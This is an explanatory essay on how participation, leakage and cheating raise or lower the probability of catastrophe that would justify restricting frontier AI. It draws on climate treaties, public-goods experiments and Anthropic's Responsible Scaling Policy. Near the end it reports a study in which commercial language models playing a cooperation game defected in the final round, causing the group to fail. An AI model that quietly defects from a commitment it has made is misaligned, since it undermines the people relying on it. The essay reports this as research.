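# How participation, leakage and cheating change the probability of catastrophe that would justify restricting AI

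## The break-even probability and the three quantities that move it

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that stops, slows or caps the development of the most capable AI systems. Proposals include a temporary pause on training stronger models, minimum shares of computing power for safety research, and a ceiling on the monthly risk any one company may run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several such rules, most of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Supporters of these rules want to prevent a catastrophe, which in Gan's model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In other work, it means an event that kills billions of people. The rules also delay useful products and may cause those who obey them to fall behind competitors who don't.

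Whether the restriction is worth that cost depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and estimates differ widely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. An analyst can make progress without settling this dispute by calculating the break-even probability, which is how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the restriction's expected benefit to equal its cost. Readers can then see whether their own estimate is above or below it.

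US regulators already use break-even analysis for harms they cannot price. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, defines it as finding the smallest value of a rule's unquantified benefits that would cover its unquantified costs. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, reports that agencies use it widely and that the White House budget office strongly recommends it. He also criticizes it, and one of his objections matters a good deal for AI.

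### One actor and one restriction

The simplest version of the calculation comes from weather forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to the early twentieth century. Suppose a road authority can grit the roads tonight at a cost C. If it does nothing and ice forms, it loses L. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms, while doing nothing costs, on average, L multiplied by the probability of ice. So the authority should grit whenever that probability exceeds C/L. Published studies put this ratio at 0.125 for winter gritting and 0.03 for raisin drying, so raisin growers should act at a much lower probability of bad weather than road authorities.

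In the gritting model, protection removes the whole loss. An AI restriction would probably remove only part of the risk, so the formula needs one more term. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, and let r, the effectiveness, be the share of that risk which the restriction removes when everyone joins and nobody can cheat. Without the restriction the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, and the cost C comes on top. The two totals are equal when prL = C. Dividing both sides by L, and writing c for the cost ratio C/L, gives the break-even probability:

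p* = c / r

In the reference example, which uses round illustrative numbers, a restriction costs 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and removes half of the risk. So c = 1%, r = 0.5 and the break-even probability p* is 2%. If the catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value, the restriction costs 1 unit. When the probability of catastrophe is 2%, the restriction removes one percentage point of risk, which is also worth 1 unit. At 4% the restriction is worth twice its cost, and at 1% it is worth half.

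Nobody has measured r. Jones uses a baseline of 0.5 for the share of the risk that spending could remove, and varies it from 0 to 1 in his simulations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calibrates a model using a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and a regime of outside risk assessors and government caps cuts this to about 40%. That implies an r of about 0.47. The two values are close, but this is weak evidence because both are judgments. If r were 0.25, the break-even probability in the reference example would double to 4%.

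A government that is uncertain about p can still apply the break-even test by comparing the probability-weighted average of its estimates with the threshold. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 15%. The risk is then most likely far below the 2% threshold, but the average is 3.4%. The restriction passes because the average determines the expected benefit. Farber warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, a test that this restriction would fail. A precise threshold also does not correct a careless estimate of p, and Farber notes that agencies have a poor record of imagining rare disasters, such as deep-water oil blowouts and tsunamis that lead to reactor meltdowns.

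The rule also assumes the decision-maker cares only about average losses. A road authority can focus on the average because it faces many winter nights. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated 30-day runs of a rare hazard and found that a user who wants to limit the worst totals should tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for a user who minimises the average. The loss of human control over AI could happen only once, so there are no repeated cases to average over. A risk-averse government would therefore act at a probability below p*.

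### What a cost of 1% amounts to

A cost ratio of 1% is equivalent to more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on one statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small safety improvements that prevent one death on average. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, compared with US GDP per head of about $85,000.

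If the catastrophe kills everyone, and only people alive today count, the loss is $10 million a person, so a cost ratio c of 1% is $100,000 a person. The restriction in the reference example, with c at 1%, would therefore cost each American more than a year of output, or about 6% of GDP every year for two decades. A 2% chance of catastrophe would still justify it. A cheaper restriction that lowered GDP by 1% a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so c would be 0.085% and p*, with r still at 0.5, would be about 0.17%. Jones's main point of comparison is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. A single year's loss of that size corresponds to a break-even probability of roughly 0.07%.

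His own model also has a threshold. It assumes a decade of spending on safety, a 1% risk at the end of it and diminishing returns to each extra dollar. Spending nothing is best only if the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the lives at stake is below 1. This product equals 3 at the baseline values and rises in proportion to the risk, so the threshold must lie near a risk of 0.33%. This is well below the 2% of the reference example because a government can begin with the most effective dollar of safety spending and stop when returns fall, whereas a restriction that costs more than a year's output is a single large purchase. At the 1% baseline, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. But in about a third of 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best policy is to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it.

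*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar order of magnitude with a different model. In its model, a planner facing a 1% probability of doom would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk. Jones told his university's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that nobody has to believe in a 90% probability before wanting to do something.

There are good reasons to doubt the $10 million figure, however. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines US spending to reduce another extinction risk, the impact of a large asteroid. By Chevalier's rough calculation, that spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as the benchmark for a ten-year horizon. If people valued protection from extinction at a tenth of the official rate, a restriction with the same dollar cost would have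 ten times the cost ratio, and the reference threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. As she acknowledges, her figure may instead reflect how badly voters and legislatures handle very small probabilities, in which case it is weak evidence of what lives are worth.

Jones also runs a case with modest concern for future generations, which triples the value at stake and would cut the reference threshold to about 0.7%. His earlier work, however, found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A restriction that delays medical advances would lose lives as well as output, so c could be well above an estimate based on lost GDP alone, which would raise the threshold.

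### Participation, leakage and defection

So far we have assumed that one actor decides for the whole world. In practice, some developers stay out of a restriction, some activity moves to places it doesn't cover, and some signatories cheat. Suppose there are 100 units of dangerous activity worldwide, such as large training runs for frontier models.

The participation share, s, is the share of that activity that those who join carry out. If the companies and countries that sign account for 60 of the 100 units, s is 0.6. The number of signatories does not by itself affect s, so a hundred countries without a large data centre would add nothing to it.

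The leakage rate, ℓ, is the number of units added outside for each unit the members stop. If the members stop 60 units and 18 appear elsewhere because customers, chips or engineers have moved, ℓ is 18/60, or 0.3, and the net reduction is 42 units. Leakage can also be negative. If outsiders learned most of their methods from the firms that stopped, they might slow down too. With ℓ = −0.2, stopping 60 units inside would reduce the total by 72.

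The defection probability, d, is the chance that a signatory secretly continues. For a large group, d can also be treated as the expected share of covered activity that continues. If each signatory has a 10% chance of cheating, on average 6 of the 60 covered units continue and 54 stop.

Multiplying the three together gives the effective coverage, the share of the world's dangerous activity that really stops:

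g = s(1 − ℓ)(1 − d)

With all three imperfections at once, the restriction covers 60 units, of which 54 stop. Leakage then restores 30% of those 54, or 16.2 units, leaving a net reduction of 37.8. So g is 0.378, compared with coverage of 0.6.

The simplest assumption is that risk falls in proportion to the activity stopped, so stopping 37.8% of the activity delivers 37.8% of the benefit of a universal restriction. A more general form raises g, the share of activity stopped, to a power k, called the curvature, with k = 1 giving the proportional case. With k = 2, stopping half of the activity delivers only a quarter of the benefit, and most of the gain comes near full coverage. Values of k above 1 fit a world in which one remaining developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, so stopping most of the others mainly changes who causes it.

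The expected benefit to the world is then p × r × g^k × L. If only the costs to those who join count, the cost is s × C, because they carry on a share s of the activity and give it up. Setting benefit equal to cost gives the general formula:

p* = (c/r) × s/g^k

In the running case, with k = 1, this is 2% × 0.6/0.378, or about 3.2%. Together, the three imperfections raise the threshold by surprisingly little, just over one percentage point.

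### Why the three quantities can cancel

When k = 1, participation s cancels because it appears once in the cost and once inside g, and the formula becomes (c/r) divided by (1 − ℓ)(1 − d). A club with a tenth of the world's activity therefore has the same break-even probability as a club with nine-tenths, provided leakage and cheating are equally common in both. Compared with a universal restriction, the small club's restriction has a tenth of the cost and removes a tenth as much risk.

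Leakage and defection survive only because of a choice about whose gains count. The cost s × C assumes that all covered activity is a pure loss. But the 16.2 units that moved abroad still earn money for someone, and so do the 6 units that continue in secret. An analyst who takes the whole world's side should subtract those gains. The world then gives up only the activity that has really stopped, a share g of the total, and the net cost is g × C. With k = 1 the benefit is also proportional to g:

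p* = (c × g)/(r × g) = c/r

If risk is proportional to activity, and every unit of activity is equally valuable and equally dangerous, all three quantities cancel and the threshold returns to 2%. A restriction that prevents less risk also gives up proportionally less value, so an agreement with partial participation, leakage and some cheating requires the same probability of catastrophe as a perfect one. Under these assumptions, the result contradicts the common argument that restrictions are pointless unless everybody joins.

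The size of the result does change. Suppose p is 4%, which is high enough to justify the restriction. In the example with 100 units of value at stake, the universal version saves 2 units at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. The version with g = 0.378 saves 0.756 at a cost of 0.378, for a net gain of 0.378. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 4% to about 3.2%, while the universal version lowers it to 2%. The weak restriction is still better than nothing, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

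The cancellation depends on some strong assumptions. One is that members of an agreement count the profits of foreign rivals and cheats as benefits. They have little reason to count the rivals' profits, and even less to count the cheats'. Once they leave those gains out, ℓ and d raise the threshold again, which is why the running case gives 3.2% and not 2%. The cancellation also assumes that activity earns as much after it relocates, but moving is wasteful. If relocated activity earned only 80% of what it earned at home, the threshold would be about 2.2% even with every gain included.

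Relocated activity may also be more dangerous than the activity it replaces, for instance because it moves to places with weaker oversight. Or the members may suffer a strategic loss, where a rival gains control or a lead while they hold back. This adds to the cost without removing any risk. In both cases, cost and benefit no longer shrink together.

Curvature has the largest effect. The table varies only k and holds the other values at those of the running case (s = 0.6, ℓ = 0.3, d = 0.1). The members' cost is 0.6% of the world's loss in every row. All figures are illustrative calculations.

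| Curvature k | Share of the catastrophe risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 155% |

Participation matters again as soon as k exceeds 1. With no leakage and no cheating, the formula becomes (c/r) × s^(1−k), so at k = 2 the break-even probability is 3.3% for a group with 60% of the activity and 20% for a group with 10%. People who say that a partial restriction is pointless are therefore assuming that k is high, usually without saying so, though no one has measured it. They have a strong case if catastrophe comes from the technology existing anywhere, because k is then high, but they are wrong if it comes from whichever developer happens to make a mistake, because k is then close to 1.

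### One country's view

Governments mostly answer to their own citizens, so suppose a country counts only its own share b of the world's loss in a catastrophe. It bears the full cost of its own restriction but receives only a share b of the benefit, so its break-even probability is the world's divided by b.

Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's dangerous activity and a quarter of the world's potential loss (b = 0.25). It restricts its developers alone, openly and without cheating (d = 0), and 30% of the activity reappears abroad (ℓ = 0.3). The restriction therefore stops 17.5% of the world's dangerous activity. Risk is proportional to activity (k = 1) and r is 0.5, so this removes 8.75% of the risk. The restriction costs the country 1% of its own stake, so the break-even probability is 1% divided by 8.75%, or about 11%.

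If all countries decide together, the activity has nowhere else to go, so ℓ is 0. Some countries may cheat, so d is assumed to be 0.1. With b equal to 1, the threshold is 2% divided by 0.9, or about 2.2%. The danger and the cost of stopping a given amount of activity are the same as in the one-country case. Most of the fivefold difference between the thresholds comes from b, which multiplies the threshold by 4, while leakage multiplies it by only 1.4. The survey medians of 5% and 10% are above the collective threshold and below the one-country threshold, so a government that fully accepted them could consistently support a treaty and refuse to act alone.

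Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show the same pattern in dollars. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and consider measures that cut its probability over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average. They deliberately value these lives low, at $7 million each discounted at 7% a year for ten years, which makes the benefit to Americans $646 billion. A $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters therefore passes the cost-benefit test on American lives alone. A $1 trillion package with the same effect fails for the United States alone but would be worth funding for a coalition that split the bill. By the same arithmetic, the United States would pay $1 trillion only if the reduction were at least about 0.155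 points, or would accept 0.1 points if partners covered about $354 billion.

The choice of b is partly political. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to people outside the United States when it estimated the social cost of carbon, the damage from each extra tonne of emissions. A government that did the same for AI would move its b towards 1 and lower its threshold, even if no other country changed its behaviour.

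Chevalier thinks the national perspective is more realistic, and that the situation may be worse than a low b suggests. A country cannot keep the benefits of reducing an extinction risk for itself, so others can free-ride on its efforts. In her asteroid example, only the United States and Europe spend meaningful sums. For AI, she raises the more troubling possibility that if the United States limits its own development, countries that care more about immediate economic gains might respond in ways that raise the risk. That response would mean a high ℓ in the formula, and if ℓ is high enough, the formula has no usable answer.

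### Results above 100% and equations without a solution

The last row of the table gives a break-even probability of 155%, which means that the restriction would not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain. Members would pay 1.55 times what it could save. The size of the number still shows how far the design is from being worthwhile. At 155%, cutting the cost by 40% would lower the threshold to 93%, while a result of 1,000% would mean that the design is hopeless.

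The sign of effective coverage, g, has to be checked before the formula is used, because there is no break-even probability when g is zero or negative. If every unit removed inside reappears outside, ℓ is 1 and g is 0. The restriction then has a cost and no benefit, so no value of p can justify it. If ℓ is 1.2, the restriction increases dangerous activity, and for k = 1 the formula returns −10%. A reader could take this negative threshold to mean that the restriction is justified at any probability, but it is justified at none. With k = 2 the error is harder to notice, because squaring g removes the negative sign. For s = 0.6, ℓ = 1.2 and d = 0, the formula gives a plausible 83%, even though the restriction makes the world more dangerous.

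Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example of restrictions that raise global risk. In its model, a leading country slows its developers while a follower six months behind keeps racing. Two of the domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a required delay before developers may use new models for their own research, lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raise the global one. Both rules slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The numbers come from a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. But if the real world resembled that scenario, those two rules would have no break-even probability from a global point of view and would not be justified even if they cost nothing.

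The equation can also have no solution for a purely mathematical reason, which matters only when the probabilities are large. The simple formula assumes that a restriction removes a fixed share of the probability of catastrophe. Many models instead apply the reduction to the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in each month given that it has not happened yet. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the conversion. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

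Halving the hazard is almost the same as halving the probability when both are small. In the reference example, the threshold moves from 2% to 2.01%, and the one-country figure moves from 11% to 12%. But at a probability of 75%, halving the hazard lowers the probability only to 50%, which removes a third of the risk instead of half. This reduction of 25 percentage points is the largest possible. Above 75% the benefit shrinks, because when catastrophe is nearly certain, half the hazard is still enough to cause it. A restriction that sacrifices 30% of everything at stake therefore has no break-even probability under the hazard version, although the simple formula would put it at 60%.

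## Climate agreements: participation and leakage with measured values

Economists have studied participation and leakage longest in climate policy, where they have data from working carbon markets as well as models. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so each country gains from everybody's cuts but pays only for its own, which encourages free-riding. Nordhaus (2015) cites the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, as an example. The United States withdrew in 2001, and in 2002 the treaty covered only about 30% of world emissions.

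### The price of making up for absent countries

When some countries stay out of a climate agreement, the members can still reach a global target by cutting more themselves. The participation function in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate, is a formula for what this costs. Nordhaus discusses the function in his book *A Question of Balance* (2008). *The Impact of Treaty Nonparticipation on the Costs of Slowing Global Warming* (Nordhaus 2009) addresses the same problem.

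In DICE, the cost of cutting a share μ of emissions is proportional to μ^θ, with θ = 2.8, so cutting twice as much costs about seven times as much (2^2.8 ≈ 7.0). Each further tonne costs more because countries make the cheapest cuts first, such as closing their oldest coal plants.

Suppose a treaty aims to cut world emissions by 20%, and its members produce half of those emissions. To reach the goal alone, they have to cut their own emissions by 40%. Doubling their cut costs them seven times as much relative to the size of their economies, but only half of the world is paying, so the total is about 3.5 times the cost of the same global cut with everyone taking part. If μ is the global cut, s is the members' share of emissions and θ is the cost exponent, the cost changes from μ^θ to s × (μ/s)^θ, which is the original cost multiplied by s^(1−θ).

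The table applies this multiplier to the reference example, where the break-even probability is 2% if everyone participates. The figures in the last column are illustrative calculations.

| Share of emissions covered (s) | Cost multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 75% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.0% |
| 25% | 12 | 24% |

Nordhaus's book reports the same penalties as percentages, about 70% extra when the treaty covers three-quarters of emissions and about 250% extra when it covers half.

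These numbers are consistent with the earlier result that participation cancels out of the formula when risk is proportional to activity. In that case, a small group gave up only its own share of the activity, whereas here it tries to achieve the whole world's reduction. The penalty is the extra cost of making the absent countries' cuts. If the coalition cut only its own emissions, by 20%, the threshold would stay at 2%.

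Participation also limits the size of the global cut, because no group can cut more than all of its own emissions. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, report that 38 emissions trading systems were running in 2025 and covered about 23% of world emissions. If these systems had to meet a global target alone, the multiplier would be about 14 and the reference threshold about 28%, and they could not achieve a global cut of more than about 23%.

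### How much pollution moves abroad

The participation function assumes that emissions in countries outside the treaty stay the same, but a carbon price inside the treaty can raise them. Factories inside lose orders to factories outside, or companies build their next plant outside. Members also burn less coal and oil, which lowers the world price of these fuels and encourages other countries to burn more. Climate economists express this effect as a leakage rate, which is ℓ in the general formula.

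*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranges from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a border carbon adjustment, which taxes imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, the range is −5% to 15% and the mean is 6%. Some leakage remains because a border tax does not address cheaper fuel on the world market. Chen and colleagues reviewed a newer and more varied set of 25 modelling studies and found a mean of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%.

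These are all model results. The next table shows how they would change the reference threshold, first for members who stop only their own share of the activity, and then for a coalition with half of world emissions that insists on a global cut of 20%. Leakage costs more in the second case because the coalition has to make up for the leaked emissions with its most expensive cuts.

| Leakage rate | Source of the rate | Threshold, own share only | Threshold, full global cut |
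|---|---|---|---|
| −8% | Lowest estimate, Chen and colleagues | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 6% | Mean with border adjustment, Branger and Quirion | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 14% | Mean without it, Branger and Quirion | 2.3% | 11% |
| 27% | Mean, Chen and colleagues | 2.7% | 17% |
| 90% | Highest estimate, Chen and colleagues | 20% | none |

The last row has no threshold in the final column because the members would have to cut four times as much as they emit. Apart from that case, leakage at the modelled rates has little effect on the threshold for a coalition with modest aims. For an ambitious coalition, leakage more than doubles the threshold only at the higher of the two means.

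Leakage also depends on who takes part, so ℓ and s don't move independently. In a model by Paroussos and others, which Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness is 28% when the European Union acts alone and 3% when China joins. In both reviews, leakage falls as participation grows, but by different amounts. Covering another 10% of world emissions lowers it by about 4.7 percentage points in the newer review and by a little over one point in Branger and Quirion's. The reviews also differ on whether models of the whole economy give higher or lower leakage than models of single industries, so the means are a rough guide at best.

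Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three observational studies of operating carbon markets and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. Dechezleprêtre and others looked for leakage inside multinational companies that operate both in and outside the EU and found no evidence of it. But most of the trade studies cover years in which European governments gave vulnerable industries free permits. They show that a carbon market with generous protection caused little leakage, and a stricter market might cause more.

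Four studies of company investment show a clear shift away from regulated areas, in Europe and in China's pilot markets. The Chinese shift appeared within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Many models assume that capital can't move between countries, so they omit the leakage channel with the strongest observational evidence. But the four studies count subsidiaries and investments, not tonnes of emissions, so they don't provide a value of ℓ for the formula. The low leakage figures from trade are best read as short-run rates, and the long-run rate remains unknown.

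The argument for negative leakage rests mainly on technology. If a carbon price leads companies to develop cheaper clean methods, factories elsewhere may adopt them voluntarily. Companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama carbon markets cut emissions at their unregulated sites too. Economists have described a second mechanism, in which regulated industries draw clean resources away from other industries, whose output then falls. At a leakage rate of −20%, the reference threshold would drop from 2% to about 1.7%. Negative leakage could happen, but the case for expecting it is weaker. None of Branger and Quirion's estimates is negative without a border adjustment, and the newer review contains no observational studies of technology spreading abroad.

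### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard example of a treaty whose rules changed participation and leakage. It banned members from trading the controlled gases with countries that stayed out, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett analyses these bans in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

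The ban lowered leakage because a chemical company that moved production to a non-member could no longer sell back to the members. It raised participation because staying out meant losing those markets, and each new member made the loss larger for the countries still outside. Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries are often reluctant to follow through. Barrett explains that outsiders could believe this threat because, without the ban, members' industries would have lost business to them. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

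In the reference example, a trade measure lowers the threshold more by bringing in new members than by cutting leakage. A coalition with half of the activity and 14% leakage that aims for the full global reduction has a threshold of 11%. If the measure cuts leakage to 6% and changes nothing else, the threshold falls to 8.3%. If it also raises participation to three-quarters, the threshold falls to 4%.

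Climate treaties have no comparable ban. In Nordhaus's model, countries form no large, stable coalition to cut carbon unless members impose trade penalties on non-members. Border adjustments would be a mild penalty of this kind, and they shift part of the cost onto non-members. Branger and Quirion note that this could either persuade outsiders to join or provoke a trade war. The ozone treaty also had advantages that carbon treaties lack. Companies found affordable substitutes for the gases, and rich members paid poorer members' extra costs, so the treaty's success doesn't show that trade measures alone would be enough elsewhere.

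### Games with a stated probability of disaster

Models of climate agreements assume that countries calculate correctly. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested what people do when they know the probability of a shared loss. In each group, six students started with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone lost all of it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, announced beforehand. Ten groups played at each probability. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

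The break-even probability in this game is 50%. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps the remaining €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €40 with probability 1 − p, or €40 × (1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = 50%. The formula c/r gives the same answer, because the contribution costs half of what is at stake and removes the whole risk.

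By this standard, the groups at 10% were right to miss the target, though any money they put in was wasted. At 50%, success and failure were worth the same on average. Failure was costly at 90%, where half of the groups fell short. A successful group would have kept €20 a player, compared with an average of €4 if nobody contributed.

One reason is that the 50% figure assumes everyone else will pay. Suppose a player expects the others to contribute so little that the target is out of reach. If p is the probability of disaster, paying €20 leaves the player with €20 × (1 − p) on average, while paying nothing leaves €40 × (1 − p). Paying into an effort that is going to fail is therefore worse at every probability below 100%, and at 100% the player loses everything either way. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proves that "nobody contributes" is a stable outcome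 at every risk level below certainty, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. It also shows that in any stable outcome that reaches the target, no player pays more than p × €40. At a risk of 60%, for instance, that limit is €24, which leaves little room for some players to cover for others.

Most players will be neither certain that the others will pay nor certain that they won't. Suppose a player has confidence q that the others will pay exactly their equal shares, and that otherwise the group fails whatever this player does. Paying and not paying then have the same average payoff when the probability of loss is 1/(1 + q). This break-even probability is 50% with full confidence, 67% with a confidence of one-half and 80% with a confidence of one-quarter. At an announced risk of 50%, a player who cares only about average payoffs therefore needs full confidence in the other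 five players. At 90%, a confidence of 11% is enough, yet only half the groups succeeded. Real players probably also disliked paying for others who held back, or hoped that someone else would make up the difference.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in that game know that €120 will save them, but governments rarely know how much is enough. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew the threshold for catastrophe with groups that knew only the range in which it lay. Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had no such effect.

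A small change to the six-player game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between €80 and €160, and each player has contributed €20. One more euro from a player raises the chance of reaching the target by 1/80. That player has €20 left to protect, so the extra euro is worth about €0.25p to them. It costs them €1 unless the disaster would have taken that euro anyway, which happens with probability 0.5p. The player breaks even when 0.25p = 1 − 0.5p, or p = 133%. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the player should keep the euro.

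For the group, the break-even probability is 50%, because the six players together have €120 to protect and the same euro is worth 1.5p to them. At a risk of 90%, everyone would be better off if they all paid a little more, even though each player would gain individually by paying a little less. When the target is known to be €120, by contrast, the player whose last euro completes the sum protects all of their own savings with it.

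In this example, at a risk of 90%, an extra euro pays for itself once the range is narrower than about €33, such as €104 to €136. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg similarly found that groups cooperated again when the uncertainty was small enough. Research that narrows the range can therefore make an agreement easier to sustain even if the best estimate of the threshold doesn't change.

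### The same game with AI models as players

Huynh and colleagues had five commercial language models play the ten-round game. In the main test, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk, from 0% to 100%, with ten games at each level. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero, close to the equal share of 20 units, even at 10%, where contributing that much was a waste. Four of the five also contributed at 0%, when there was no disaster to prevent.

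In separate questions, three of the models mostly identified which choice paid more and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions in the game did not change, so arithmetic errors alone don't explain the result. Adding an instruction that only the player's own payoff mattered made one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, respond to the size of the risk, contributing an average of 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

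Success rates alone would overstate how well these players did. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game because they split the cost equally at every risk level, including those where contributing wasn't worth it. Groups of Grok 4.20 also always succeeded, but contributed far more than the target required. Groups of Qwen3-235B paid their shares for nine rounds and then mostly paid nothing in the last, so they reached the target in only 2% of games.

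The mixed groups are more relevant to cheating. When one Qwen player replaced one of six Gemini players, the group went from succeeding in every game to succeeding in 11 out of 30. A single missed contribution in the last round, 2 units out of 120 or less than 2% of the total, was enough to lose the whole benefit, which corresponds to a very high curvature k in the general formula. Groups that contributed more than necessary could still succeed with the same player. The test covers five models, mostly under one form of instructions, so it is weak evidence about AI systems in general and no evidence about how governments behave. It does show that a plan with no margin can fail because of one small defection, even when everyone else contributes in full.

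### What carries over to AI

A climate coalition can make up for absent countries because emissions add up. One tonne less in Europe offsets one tonne more elsewhere, though each further tonne costs more to cut. If the danger from AI also grew with the total amount of frontier development, a coalition could compensate in the same way by restricting its own developers more tightly, up to the point of stopping them completely. The cost exponent of 2.8 describes energy systems and wouldn't carry over, but the cost of restricting AI might also rise faster than the amount of development cut.

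This method fails in the high-k case, where a single AI project is enough for a catastrophe. A coalition that has stopped all of its own development has nothing left to cut, so it can't compensate for the projects outside and no multiplier applies. Its members would have to change what outsiders do. The Montreal bans are a more useful precedent for this than carbon prices, provided the members control something that outsiders need, such as advanced chips.

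The problem of trust carries over to AI restrictions, but each participant risks less. Contributing took half of everything a player had in the student game, whereas the restriction in the reference example takes 1%. If that restriction works only when everyone else complies, the break-even probability of catastrophe is roughly 2% divided by q, a participant's confidence that the others will comply. The threshold is about 4% when q is one-half and about 17% when q is one-tenth. Joining a restriction with such a small sacrifice can therefore be worthwhile even for a participant who considerably doubts the others, though no probability of catastrophe is high enough if q is zero.

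Negotiators over AI would also face the harder of Barrett and Dannenberg's two situations. Climate scientists can at least measure emissions and estimate how much warming they cause, but nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. A government therefore can't tell whether its own restraint is keeping the world below that level. It can agree that the world should hold back and still conclude that its own developers should go a little further.

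## One AI company pauses while its competitors continue

The smallest restriction on AI is one that a company imposes on itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted one in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the later change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

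In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) narrowed the company's commitment to delay development to two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a highly capable model and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor at that level can already make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

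### Anthropic's reasoning as a claim about participation

Anthropic writes in its new policy that the level of risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

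The first part of this argument is that one company's participation share s is small. From society's point of view, which Anthropic adopts, that alone is no reason to reject a pause, because participation cancels out when risk is proportional to activity. The part about weak protections is a stronger objection to pausing, because a pause that makes the remaining developers more dangerous could reduce effective coverage to zero or below.

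When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and at reasonable cost. It expects the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder, and perhaps impossible without collective action. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a large lead, because it can then wait without losing its position. The second is when its competitors are all careful, because a pause would then be effective, with no careless competitor left to create the same danger.

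### Three companies that could each cause the catastrophe

A simple model shows how much the competitors matter. Suppose n companies develop frontier AI, and each would cause a catastrophe with probability q, independently of the others. (In the climate games, q stood for confidence in other players.) The world escapes only if all n companies avoid disaster, which has probability (1 − q)^n. If one company stops, the probability of escape rises to (1 − q)^(n−1). The difference is what the company achieves:

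(1 − q)^(n−1) − (1 − q)^n = q(1 − q)^(n−1)

Stopping helps only if this company would have caused a catastrophe and none of the others would have.
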